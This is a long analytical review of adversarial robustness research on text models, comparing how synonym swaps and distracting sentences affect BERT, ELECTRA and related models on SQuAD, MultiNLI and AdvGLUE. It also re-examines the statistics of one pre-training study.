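| One random distractor (AddOneSent) | 89.2 | 96% | 62% |
| Most damaging distractor (AddSent) | 79.5 | 86% | 48% |

The AddSent figure overstates people's vulnerability to distracting sentences. It counts the worst answer over as many as five versions of a passage, each shown to a different group of workers. If each group had a 3% chance of making a careless mistake on a question, at least one of five groups would make one on 14% of the questions, even if the distractors had no effect. Among the questions people answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly under AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models. AddOneSent does not select the worst answer, and people lost only 3.4 points on it.

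Jia and Liang also read 100 distractors that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. In one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the new sentence still answered the question and contradicted the right answer. Seven others had small grammatical errors. This fault rate is far lower than any of the synonym studies found, probably because crowdworkers had already corrected and screened the sentences.

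Wang and Bansal nevertheless found that some of their best model's errors involved malformed distractors that did answer the question. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 1% of its distractors, or ten, are faulty. They account for at most 2% of the errors of a weak model misled by 500 distractors, but could account for a quarter of the errors of a strong model misled by only 40. Faulty distractors can therefore limit how high strong models score even when they hardly affect the scores of weak ones.

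### Two purposes for an attack

One reply to the complaint about unnatural text is that an attacker, such as someone trying to get an advertisement past a spam filter, does not have to write naturally. In 2017, Jia and Liang used altered passages to measure language understanding, but they noted that resistance to attack can be a goal in its own right for tasks such as spam detection.

A test of language understanding needs text that a competent reader would handle without difficulty. If the altered sentence is nonsense, a wrong answer is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary English. In a security test, however, awkward grammar and odd synonyms are fair if an attacker would actually send them, and a high attack success rate is a warning even if people find the texts strange.

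Label preservation matters for both purposes. If the changes remove the offer from an advertisement, the filter correctly lets it through and the spammer gains nothing.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) argues that when people will also see the text, an effective attack must keep the properties they care about and pass as human writing. In the study, 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some produced by one of nine attacks. They identified 60.3% of the attacked texts as altered by a computer. The paper takes this as evidence that current attacks would not work where people are involved. That seems too strong, since participants missed about 40% of the attacked texts, and someone skimming a message without looking for alterations would probably miss more.

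Wang and colleagues let the attacker query the whole defended system, which is the more useful experiment for security. When their detector flags a text, the system makes three altered copies, using transformations based on TextFlint's code, and averages the predictions. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.7% to 66.8% on MR and from 12.4% to 90.3% on IMDB, with no loss on ordinary text.

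### Which criticisms apply to fixed swaps

Most of this dispute concerns search-based attacks. Part of it doesn't apply to SwapSyn, because only a search disproportionately selects unfair texts. Suppose 5% of the allowed versions of every text change the correct label. The answer key would mark a perfect reader wrong on each of those versions, so the perfect reader would get the same scores as the invented model A above, 95% with one random swap per text and 8% after 50 random tries.

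| Criticism | WordNet SwapSyn | Search-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | Applies | Applies |
| Wrong word endings | Applies | Applies |
| More changes, more chances of a fault | Applies, up to ten changes by default | Applies, often without a limit |
| Selection of texts whose label has changed | Does not apply | Applies |
| Drift from the original in small steps | Does not apply | Applies to TextFooler |

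SwapSyn uses the same WordNet synonym lists as PWWS and does not try to identify which sense of a word is meant, so Chiang and Lee's main criticism applies fully to SwapSyn. Their 75% figure may not hold for it, because PWWS picks the synonym that most harms the model's prediction, and such synonyms probably have the wrong sense more often.

Synonym swaps are also somewhat less likely to make a test unfair in reading comprehension than in classification, because TextFlint leaves the answer unchanged and many swaps fall in sentences unrelated to the question. In a 250-token passage with ten swaps, a 25-token answer sentence would receive one on average. However, none of these studies asked people to answer questions about passages after a synonym swap, so there is no human score to compare with a model's score on SwapSyn.

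The same gap exists for TextFlint's AddSentDiverse. The human F1 of 89.2 was measured on distractors that crowdworkers had corrected, whereas TextFlint inserts its sentences unchecked, including any that happen to answer the question. *TextFlint* reports no human ratings for this transformation. Part of BERT's fall from 87.1 to 32.5 on that test may therefore come from faulty distractors. Measuring how much would require repeating Jia and Liang's human test on TextFlint's output.

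## Comparisons of released models under the same tests

If the pre-training objective strongly affects robustness, the effect might appear when several released models are run on the same fixed test, including its faulty distractors.

### AddSentDiverse on SQuAD

*TextFlint* gives scores for systems that predate BERT and have no language-model pre-training, and for four pre-trained language models. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, were mainly interested in prompted GPT models, but they added three fine-tuned ones: DeBERTa, SpanBERT and LUKE. They reprinted the earlier scores for BERT and the other pre-trained models, so the two papers do not confirm each other. These are the EM scores on SQuAD 1.1, the original version of the dataset:

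| Model | Language-model pre-training | EM before | EM after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | No | 68.10 | 22.68 | 33% |
| DrQA | No | 70.34 | 35.34 | 50% |
| QANet | No | 70.67 | 19.34 | 27% |
| R-Net | No | 71.31 | 26.55 | 37% |
| FusionNet | No | 72.21 | 34.40 | 48% |
| BERT | Yes | 79.25 | 27.93 | 35% |
| DistilBERT | Yes | 79.43 | 25.53 | 32% |
| XLNet | Yes | 81.37 | 32.12 | 39% |
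| ALBERT | Yes | 84.70 | 35.87 | 42% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 88.29 | 42.24 | 48% |
| SpanBERT | Yes | 88.64 | 46.72 | 53% |
| LUKE | Yes | 90.21 | 52.73 | 58% |

The first four pre-trained models scored about eleven points higher than the five older systems on the original questions, but they retained no more of their score when the distractor was added, averaging 37% compared with 39%. DrQA even beat BERT on the questions with the distractor, by 35.34 to 27.93. The test has 9,292 questions, so the sampling error on each score is only about half a point. It is unclear why the distractor hurt DrQA less.

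Among the seven pre-trained models, the retained share rises with the original score. Only BERT and DistilBERT, whose original scores differ by 0.2 points, are out of order. Whatever makes one of these models better at SQuAD also seems to make it harder to distract. The older systems don't show this pattern.

The pattern reverses on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT retained 41% of its EM, SpanBERT 34% and DeBERTa 32%, although the last two again had much higher original scores. One possible reason is that a model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 can decline to answer. A distractor about the bridge at Brenk closely resembles the near matches in that dataset's unanswerable questions, so a model that has learned to reject those might decline, which always counts as a mistake on this test. EM scores alone cannot distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer such as "Jeff Dean".

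### Rewording the same passages

TextFlint's PerturbAnswer transformation rewords the sentence that contains the answer without adding a competing sentence. It lowered the average EM of the models in *TextFlint* from 74.66 to 58.06, which is 78% of the original score, compared with 38% under AddSentDiverse. Changing the order of the sentences lowered scores by only about 1%.

Pre-training seems to help with rewording. Under PerturbAnswer, the five older systems retained between 75% and 78% of their EM, and the seven pre-trained models retained between 78% and 85%. DrQA was the best of the older systems against distractors but the worst of them under PerturbAnswer, as one would expect if oversensitivity and overstability are separate weaknesses.

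The ranking changed again in a third test, in which a masked language model replaced words in the question. BERT retained 89% of its EM, DeBERTa 68% and LUKE 67%. This result is hard to interpret because the replacements can change the question's meaning, for example from "Who designed the bridge?" to "Who owned the bridge?"

### Synonyms and added sentences on MultiNLI

TextFlint's developers also tested eight models on MultiNLI, the full name of the MNLI dataset, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, TextFlint's AddSent transformation adds irrelevant text to the pair. It shares its name with Jia and Liang's attack, but there is no question to imitate and no fake answer. The scores are accuracy before and after, with the retained share in brackets:

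| Model | Synonyms (SwapSyn) | Added sentence (AddSent) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.45 → 77.49 (92%) | 84.43 → 55.27 (65%) |
| BERT-large | 86.38 → 79.17 (92%) | 86.36 → 58.19 (67%) |
| XLNet-base | 86.35 → 79.64 (92%) | 86.33 → 57.65 (67%) |
| XLNet-large | 88.66 → 82.34 (93%) | 88.63 → 63.37 (71%) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.15 → 80.59 (92%) | 87.13 → 57.25 (66%) |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.15 → 84.76 (94%) | 90.12 → 67.73 (75%) |
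| ALBERT-base | 84.09 → 76.96 (92%) | 84.09 → 53.59 (64%) |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.83 → 84.32 (94%) | 89.89 → 79.11 (88%) |
| Average | 87.15 → 80.66 (93%) | 87.12 → 61.52 (71%) |

Synonym substitution lowered BERT-base's score by 7.0 points and RoBERTa-large's by 5.4, and none of the eight models did much better or worse than the rest. Some of that loss must come from SwapSyn's errors in word sense and word endings, so correct synonyms would probably lower scores less. Adding a distracting sentence lowered scores by 25.6 points on average and showed much clearer differences between the models.

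A model that guesses among three labels is right about a third of the time, which makes the retained shares look better than they are. Subtracting 33.3 from every score gives the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$\frac{80.66 - 33.3}{87.15 - 33.3} \approx 88\%, \qquad \frac{61.52 - 33.3}{87.12 - 33.3} \approx 52\%.$$

On SQuAD, a guess almost never matches the answer exactly, so the uncorrected shares there need no such adjustment.

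### Why an added sentence does more damage

A synonym swap leaves most of the evidence in place. If "designed" becomes "planned", Maria Voss is still the only person in the passage about Arle, and a model can identify her from the words "bridge" and "Arle". The distractor keeps those clues but adds a second person with nearly the same ones, so the model has to notice that this person's town is wrong.

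Fine-tuning on SQuAD also gives the model more practice with synonyms than with sentences that match the question in every respect but one.

The models' resistance to synonyms may also be partly due to the overstability that distractors exploit. TextFlint's SwapAnt test uses antonyms to create contradictory sentence pairs, and it lowered average accuracy from 88.58 to 65.25. If the models' answers had stayed the same under SwapSyn because the models captured the new words' meanings, they should have classified more of these pairs as contradictions.

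*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Stronger training against word swaps made the models steadily more resistant to swaps but did not reliably protect them against inserted content. Training against insertions also did not reliably protect them against swaps.

### What each model learned to predict

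If the objective explained the differences between these models, those with similar objectives should have similar scores. Most of them learned to fill in hidden words, with some variations:

| Model | What it predicted in pre-training | Some other differences from BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Hidden words, and whether one passage followed another | |
| DistilBERT | Hidden words, while imitating BERT's predictions | Half as many layers |
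| RoBERTa | Hidden words | About ten times as much text, longer training |
| ALBERT | Hidden words, and which of two passages came first | All layers share the same weights |
| XLNet | Words in a shuffled order, each from those earlier in that order | A different way of representing position |
| SpanBERT | Hidden runs of words, partly from the words on either side | Trains on single stretches of text, not pairs |
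| LUKE | Hidden words and hidden Wikipedia entities | Starts from RoBERTa's weights |
| DeBERTa | Hidden words | Represents a word's content and position separately |

LUKE's result is the most suggestive because its pre-training makes it predict which person, place or organisation a text refers to, and TextFlint's distractors often differ from the true sentence only in a name. However, LUKE also inherits what RoBERTa learned from its larger collection of text. BERT and LUKE probably also differ in size. Devlin and colleagues reported an EM of 80.8 for the smaller BERT and 84.1 for the larger one, so the BERT in the SQuAD table is probably the smaller version, whereas LUKE's score of 90.21 suggests a large model.

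The MultiNLI results include model sizes, and they suggest that size can affect robustness more than the pre-training objective does. The four base models were pre-trained with different objectives, but all retained between 64% and 67% of their accuracy when TextFlint added a sentence to the input. The two ALBERT models were both pre-trained with masked language modelling, but the smaller retained 64% and the larger 88%, the lowest and highest results on this test.

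A larger model can be less robust than a smaller one. Chen and colleagues ran the same AddSent test on SNLI, a similar dataset, where BERT-base retained 90% of its accuracy and BERT-large only 65%. The two models have the same pre-training objective and text, and their original scores differ by less than half a point. Since models with the same objective can differ this much, a single gap between two models is weak evidence about the objective's effect.

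The best hint of a real effect is in the antonym test, SwapAnt, where XLNet-base retained 81% of its accuracy, compared with 73% for RoBERTa-base, 65% for BERT-base and 57% for ALBERT-base. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 255 pairs, which would put the sampling error at about three points per score, so the gap between XLNet and BERT is probably real. XLNet's shuffled prediction order or its different architecture could be responsible.

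Neither table includes a model trained with replaced-token detection or a fine-tuned next-word model, so the main question would remain unanswered even if the models matched perfectly in size and data. The small loss from synonyms is also weak evidence about the "furry" problem, because all eight MultiNLI models learned to predict the original words and there is no model without that training to compare them with.

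### AdvGLUE, a test with human filtering

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a benchmark that avoids some of the faults in automatic tests. They applied 14 attack methods to five of the GLUE tasks. For most of the automatic attacks, they searched for altered texts that fooled one of three targets (a BERT model, a RoBERTa model or a group of RoBERTa models) and kept those that also fooled the other two. They discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

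The breakdown later in the paper does not support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool the other models or changing too many words. Of the examples that reached the crowdworkers, 50% to 70% failed, which is still a high rate and agrees with the human studies of synonym attacks. The paper reports a human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished test, depending on the task. That figure compares one annotator with the majority, and the four-out-of-five rule alone would put it at about 80% or higher.

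| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Synonyms from word vectors | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 42.02 | 24.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 56.54 | 41.89 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.04 | 42.20 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.71 | 49.14 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 65.07 | 47.22 |

Each model scored at least 14 points lower on distraction than on synonyms, which fits the TextFlint results. The distractions here are random web addresses and user names, or phrases such as "and false is not true". The comparison is inexact because the two columns average over different tasks, and because Wang and colleagues considered the distractions valid by design and did not send them to the crowdworkers.

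AdvGLUE also contains 57 examples made from Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The model is given a question and a distracting sentence, and must classify the sentence as not answering the question. BERT was right on 11% of them, RoBERTa on 35%, ALBERT on 44%, T5 on 53% and DeBERTa on 54%. With so few examples, differences of ten points mean little, but BERT clearly misclassified most of the sentences as answers. The true answer was not shown alongside them, so BERT was not just choosing the wrong one of two candidates.

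BERT and RoBERTa score low partly because of how the test was made. The main part of the benchmark includes only examples that models of these two kinds got wrong, and as expected, BERT does worse than random guessing on every task. This bias does not explain why ALBERT and DeBERTa do better than T5, which was pre-trained to generate missing runs of words. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa were all pre-trained with masked language modelling, but their average scores range from 33.68 to 60.86. T5 and ELECTRA (41.69), which were pre-trained with other objectives, fall inside that range.

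### Smaller comparisons and their limits

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, fine-tuned three models with clearly different objectives: BERT, the next-word model GPT-2, and T5. A language model made small changes to the test sentences, and people checked that the results were fluent and relabelled them where necessary. One group of changes replaced words with synonyms, broader or narrower terms, invented words or idioms. The scores below show how much the models' correctness changed, counting improvements as well as losses, so lower is steadier:

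| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in a text | 5.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-2 was the least steady model on the first task and the steadiest on the second. Each test has only about 100 examples, so the second row compares eight changed outcomes with three. There is no sign here that one training objective is better across tasks.

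Rankings can also depend on how many words an attacker changes. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) counted successful attacks on three classifiers. Among attacks that changed one to three words, it counted the most successes against an LSTM, fewer against BERT and the fewest against RoBERTa. The order reversed at four or more words. Many texts that fooled the LSTM after one change needed several to fool RoBERTa, so the reversal does not show that RoBERTa is weaker against large changes.

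Some comparisons are too small to use. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports that TextFooler succeeded in 94% of its attacks against BERT, while BERT-Attack succeeded in none against RoBERTa. BERT was tested on film reviews and RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0, and the RoBERTa figure comes from only seven examples. Zero successes in seven tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%.

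Newer and larger models can be easier to attack. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* tested classifiers that detect misinformation and found attacks on Gemma, Google's next-word prediction model, up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Gemma has a different training objective from BERT, but it is also much larger and was trained on far more text.

### Newer encoders

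Developers have released several successors to BERT since 2024, including ModernBERT, which keeps masked language modelling but updates the architecture and training data. Their main published comparisons use ordinary text. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports scores on GLUE and on MTEB, a collection of tests for text vectors, neither of which measures the effect of inserting a distracting sentence. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) adds a multilingual benchmark. Its 31-million-parameter model, trained with replaced-token detection, averaged 86.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for a model of similar size trained with masked language modelling.

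*Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests ModernBERT with synonyms in a detector of AI-written text that was trained on altered examples. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one, was about 0.998 under simple character changes and 0.962 under synonym replacement. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it caught only about half of the AI-written texts after paraphrasing. These results do not show whether BERT would have done worse with the same training.

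*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) made a better-matched comparison by training ModernBERT on the same French text as an existing DeBERTaV3 model. It found that DeBERTaV3 learned more from the same data and scored higher overall. However, DeBERTaV3 uses replaced-token detection and ModernBERT uses masked language modelling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training objective. The study also measured only ordinary performance, not robustness.

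Weller and colleagues released five pairs of models that are better suited to a robustness comparison. Each pair has a masked model and a next-word model matched in size and training data, and the pairs range from 17 million to a billion parameters. Weller and colleagues also continued training some models with the other objective for 50 billion tokens, but these did not overtake models that had used that objective from the start. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on SQuAD and testing them with SwapSyn and AddSentDiverse would remove the differences in size and data that complicate the tables above, though the two kinds of model would still differ in how much context they can use.

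## A controlled experiment on the pre-training objective

Released models differ in size, data and architecture, so a controlled experiment trains the same network on the same text and changes only the objective. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Language Model Pre-training on True Negatives*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. They changed the objective so that it penalized the model less for a sensible guess, then tested the result with TextFlint's synonym and distraction tests.

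### Synonyms that count as mistakes

In one of their examples, "an adaptive immune system whose ___ function is to bind antigens", the hidden word is "primary". The guess "main" is also sensible but is counted as wrong, so it is a false negative, like "furry" for "hairy".

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran two sizes of BERT on Wikipedia text and counted the wrong guesses that WordNet lists as synonyms of the hidden word. These appeared in about 7% of the sequences and made up 1% to 2% of the predictions. The share of predictions is more useful, because longer sequences have more hidden words and so more chances of containing a false negative. As the smaller BERT trained further, its share rose slightly, from 1.31% to 1.41%, which makes sense because a better model makes more sensible mistakes.

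The true rate could be higher. WordNet has synonyms for only 62.5% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, excluding stop words, and a guess can fit a sentence without being a synonym.

WordNet's lists also mix different senses of a word. The list that Zhang and colleagues print for "primary" contains "main", "principal" and "chief", but also "elementary" and "basal". Their list for "stay", in a sentence about soldiers who had to stay in position overnight, contains "remain" but also "stop" and "arrest". Such errors are probably rarer here than in the attacks that Chiang and Lee examined, because a masked model uses the rest of the sentence and would seldom predict "arrest". Zhang and colleagues state that their correction never accepts a wrong prediction, but concede in a note that it could in theory and say that they seldom saw this happen.

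### Hard correction

The simpler remedy, hard correction, skips a hidden word when the model's guess is on the synonym list. Let $g_i$ be the model's guess at position $i$ and $V(x_i)$ the list of synonyms for the original word $x_i$. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{i \in M,\ g_i \notin V(x_i)} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Suppose the program hides two words, "primary" in the sentence above and "you" in "i am trying to copy you onto my ipod", which is another of the paper's examples. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

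| Hidden word | Model's guess | Probability of the hidden word | Ordinary loss | Loss with hard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| primary | main | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 |
| you | happy | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | | | 4.20 | 3.00 |

Ordinary training would raise the probability of "primary" and lower that of "main". Hard correction does neither, so the model is not penalized or rewarded for predicting "main".

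The correction also depends on which word the model gives the highest probability. If it gives "primary" 0.45 and "main" 0.40, its guess is "primary", so the usual loss of 0.80 applies and training still lowers the probability of "main".

The printed list for "primary" contains "primary" itself, so the formula, read literally, would also drop the loss for correct guesses. The program presumably keeps that loss, since the counts of false negatives cover only guesses that differ from the original word.

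### Soft regularisation

Soft regularisation needs no synonym list. It keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty that is small when the guess resembles the original word. The measure of resemblance is the cosine similarity of their word vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $e(w)$ is the vector the model stores for word $w$, the penalty is

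$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \left(1 - \frac{e(x_i) \cdot e(g_i)}{\lVert e(x_i) \rVert \, \lVert e(g_i) \rVert}\right).$$

This example uses vectors with two coordinates, though real word vectors have a hundred or more. If "primary" is (0.8, 0.6) and "main" is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the penalty for this guess is 0.04. If "you" and "happy" have a similarity of 0.10, the penalty for that guess is 0.90. Adding the average penalty, 0.47, raises the total loss from 4.20 to 4.67.

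This helps "main" less than one might expect, because the ordinary loss of 1.20 still applies. The new term also can't directly change which word the model guesses, because picking the most probable word is an abrupt choice, and training by small adjustments can't work backwards through it. The term can only move the word vectors, bringing those of the hidden word and the guess closer together. It does this for synonyms like "primary" and "main", but also for unrelated words like "you" and "happy".

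Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly trained model could pull unrelated words together early on, but they argue that the ordinary loss dominates the penalty at that stage. In their smallest model, the ordinary loss fell from about 30 to 10 during training, while the penalty usually stayed between 0 and 1.

### How the remedies work in ELECTRA

ELECTRA trains two networks, so each remedy acts in two places.

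With hard correction, the generator skips the position, as BERT does, and the discriminator's correct label for "main" changes from "replaced" to "original". Suppose the discriminator gives "main" a 0.7 probability of being original. Its ordinary loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20, and training lowers that probability. With hard correction, the loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and training raises the probability.

This is a stronger change than the one in BERT, because a corrected discriminator learns to accept "main", while a corrected BERT learns nothing from it. The discriminator is also the network that users fine-tune. Clark and colleagues found that counting an exactly right guess as original moderately improved results, and hard correction extends that rule to synonyms.

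Soft regularisation also affects the discriminator, because the generator and discriminator share word vectors. When the penalty moves the vector for "main" towards the one for "primary" in the generator, the same change occurs in the discriminator.

Zhang and colleagues also applied both remedies to BERT, but they ran TextFlint only on ELECTRA. The robustness results therefore reflect the combined effect of changing replaced-token detection and changing the masked objective of ELECTRA's generator. They don't show how either remedy would affect the robustness of a plain masked model.

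### Training and ordinary scores

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of ELECTRA-small, a network with 14 million parameters: a baseline, one with hard correction and one with soft regularisation. They trained each from scratch for a million steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They trained the larger ELECTRA and the two BERTs from existing weights for another 200,000 steps. Those models had already learned from the ordinary objective, so the small models provide a better-controlled comparison.

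| Test | Model | Baseline | Hard correction | Soft regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | ELECTRA-small | 80.4 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| GLUE average | ELECTRA-base | 87.7 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
| GLUE average | BERT-base | 82.9 | 83.5 | 83.4 |
| GLUE average | BERT-large | 84.7 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| SQuAD EM | ELECTRA-small | 75.8 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| SQuAD EM | ELECTRA-base | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.6 |

Both remedies improved every average and added almost no training time. Training BERT-base took 100 hours without them, 102 with hard correction and 101 with soft regularisation.

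ELECTRA-small with hard correction did slightly worse than the baseline on three of the eight GLUE tasks, although the paper reports an improvement on every task. About two thirds of its average gain came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the score rose from 56.8 to 62.0. Clark and colleagues reported the median of ten fine-tuning runs because scores on the smaller tasks depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so some of the half-point gains may be due to chance.

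### The TextFlint results

The robustness test used AddSentDiverse and the WordNet version of SwapSyn on the three small models. The scores are EM:

| Version of ELECTRA-small | Distractor: before → after | Retained share | Synonyms: before → after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.55 → 25.60 | 32% | 80.67 → 74.67 | 93% |
| Hard correction | 82.59 → 34.13 | 41% | 82.33 → 79.67 | 97% |
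| Soft regularisation | 78.84 → 37.20 | 47% | 78.67 → 75.67 | 96% |

The baseline row adds a model trained with replaced-token detection, which the comparison of released models lacked. ELECTRA-small retained 32% of its score when TextFlint added a distracting sentence, the same share as DistilBERT, which was trained with masked language modeling. The two models were not tested on the same questions, and ELECTRA-small is a very small network, but these results show no sign that replaced-token detection makes a model unusually easy or hard to distract.

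Both remedies raised the retained share on both tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their models effectively resist the attacks, but that is too strong for the distractors, since even the best version got 63% of the questions wrong. They also suggest that hard correction works best against synonyms and soft regularisation against distractors.

### How many questions the test had

The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but the percentages reveal it. All six distraction scores are whole numbers of questions out of 293, and all six synonym scores are whole numbers out of 300:

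| Version | Distractor: right before → after (of 293) | Lost | Synonyms: right before → after (of 300) | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 236 → 75 | 161 | 242 → 224 | 18 |
| Hard correction | 242 → 100 | 142 | 247 → 239 | 8 |
| Soft regularisation | 231 → 109 | 122 | 236 → 227 | 9 |

A percentage with two decimals has about a 3% chance of matching a whole number out of 293, so six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. A multiple such as 586 would fit too, but only if all six counts happened to be even.

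The two totals are also consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues probably drew 300 questions, and AddSentDiverse failed to build a distractor for seven of them. If so, the baseline answered six of those seven correctly on the original passages, and the other two versions each answered five correctly.

The "lost" columns are net figures. An alteration can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the baseline may, for example, have lost 20 correct answers to synonyms and gained two.

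### Which differences survive sampling error

A different 300 questions would have given different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this uncertainty. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the baseline with a distractor, this is √(0.256 × 0.744 / 293), or 2.5 percentage points. For the difference between two models, the standard error is

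$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}.$$

As a rule of thumb, a difference is hard to explain by chance if it is at least about twice its standard error. The same formulas work for lost answers if $p$ is the share of questions lost and we assume that no alteration turned a wrong answer into a right one.

| Compared with the baseline | Difference | In points | Standard error | Difference divided by error |
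|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distractor** | | | | |
| Hard correction, right answers | 25 more | 8.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Hard correction, lost answers | 19 fewer | 6.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Soft regularisation, right answers | 34 more | 11.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Soft regularisation, lost answers | 39 fewer | 13.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| **Synonyms** | | | | |
| Hard correction, right answers | 15 more | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Hard correction, lost answers | 10 fewer | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
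| Soft regularisation, right answers | 3 more | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Soft regularisation, lost answers | 9 fewer | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With two remedies and two tests, there are four chances of a lucky result, so a cautious analyst would ask for a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Only the advantage of soft regularisation on distractors clearly meets that threshold, and it does so whether we compare right answers or lost answers. The evidence for hard correction on distractors is weaker. It gave more right answers than the baseline by 2.3 standard errors, but it already had six more before the distractors were added, and the difference in lost answers is only 1.6 standard errors.

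The synonym results are inconclusive. Hard correction reaches 2.0 only if no synonym swap turned a wrong answer into a right one. If that happened to five questions in each version, the figure falls to 1.5 for hard correction and 1.3 for soft regularisation. The starting score also matters, because soft regularisation lost half as many answers as the baseline but began six behind and finished only three ahead.

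The results give almost no support to the idea that hard correction works better against synonym substitution and soft regularisation works better against distracting sentences. On synonyms, hard correction beat soft regularisation by one question, but its F1 fell more, by 3.03 points compared with 2.37. On distractors, soft regularisation led by nine questions, a difference of 0.8 standard errors.

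These calculations assume that each model answered its own random set of questions, but the models all answered the same ones. Miller recommends comparing models question by question in this case, because doing so usually gives a smaller error. The difference would be convincing if the eight answers that hard correction lost were all among the 18 that the baseline lost, but the published totals don't show whether they were.

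A larger test could measure the difference between two distraction scores more precisely. TextFlint built distractors for 9,292 SQuAD questions in the comparison of released models. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points instead of 3.8. If the three models still exist, the test would require no new pre-training.

### Other sources of error

SQuAD has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. The simple formula for the standard error doesn't account for this. Miller compared it with one that does and found that the true standard error was 1.1 to 3 times as large on three tests, two of them reading tests. Soft regularisation's advantage on distractors would no longer be significant by the usual standard if the true standard error were 1.6 times the simple one. How much this matters depends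 on how Zhang and colleagues chose their 300 questions, which they don't explain. The baseline scored 80.67 on them, about two standard errors above its 75.8 on the full development set, so the sample may not be random.

Results also vary randomly between training runs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times with different seeds. The standard deviation of its results was 0.13 points on SQuAD and 0.57 on Jia and Liang's AddSent. They attribute most of the extra variation on such tests to examples that resemble each other, because a small change in the model can then change many answers at once. TextFlint's distractors seem likely to have the same problem, since they use a fixed list of fake answers.

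A standard deviation of 0.57 is still far too small to explain a gap of 11.6 points. The standard deviation would be larger on a set of only 293 questions, but probably not large enough to explain the gap. However, Zhou and colleagues started from the same pre-trained BERT each time and varied only the training on labelled data. The three ELECTRA models came from separate pre-training runs, apparently with only one run per version, and nobody has measured how much two ordinary runs of ELECTRA-small differ on this test.

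The soft-regularisation model's scores are also odd. On the full SQuAD development set, its F1 was 84.2, slightly above the baseline's 83.9, but on the original versions of the 293 questions it was 80.8, compared with the baseline's 85.1. That gap comes mostly from partial credit. Among answers that were not an exact match, both models averaged an F1 of about one third on the full set, but on the 293 questions the baseline averaged 0.23 and the soft-regularisation model only 0.09. A model that returned many empty or completely wrong answers would score like this. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues tested a different copy of the model, or scored it differently. The one result that sampling error is unlikely to explain comes from this model, so the discrepancy is a reason to repeat the experiment.

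### What might explain the gains

Zhang and colleagues speculate that hard correction helps with synonyms because the model picks up information about synonyms in pre-training. They also speculate that the penalty in soft regularisation gives the model "semantic diversity", which helps it against distractors. They report no experiment that tests either idea.

The explanation for hard correction is plausible, but the training and the test both take their synonyms from WordNet. The discriminator therefore learned to accept some of the substitutions that appear in the test, including those with the wrong sense. It might do better because it no longer detects odd words, and the advantage might disappear with synonyms from another source.

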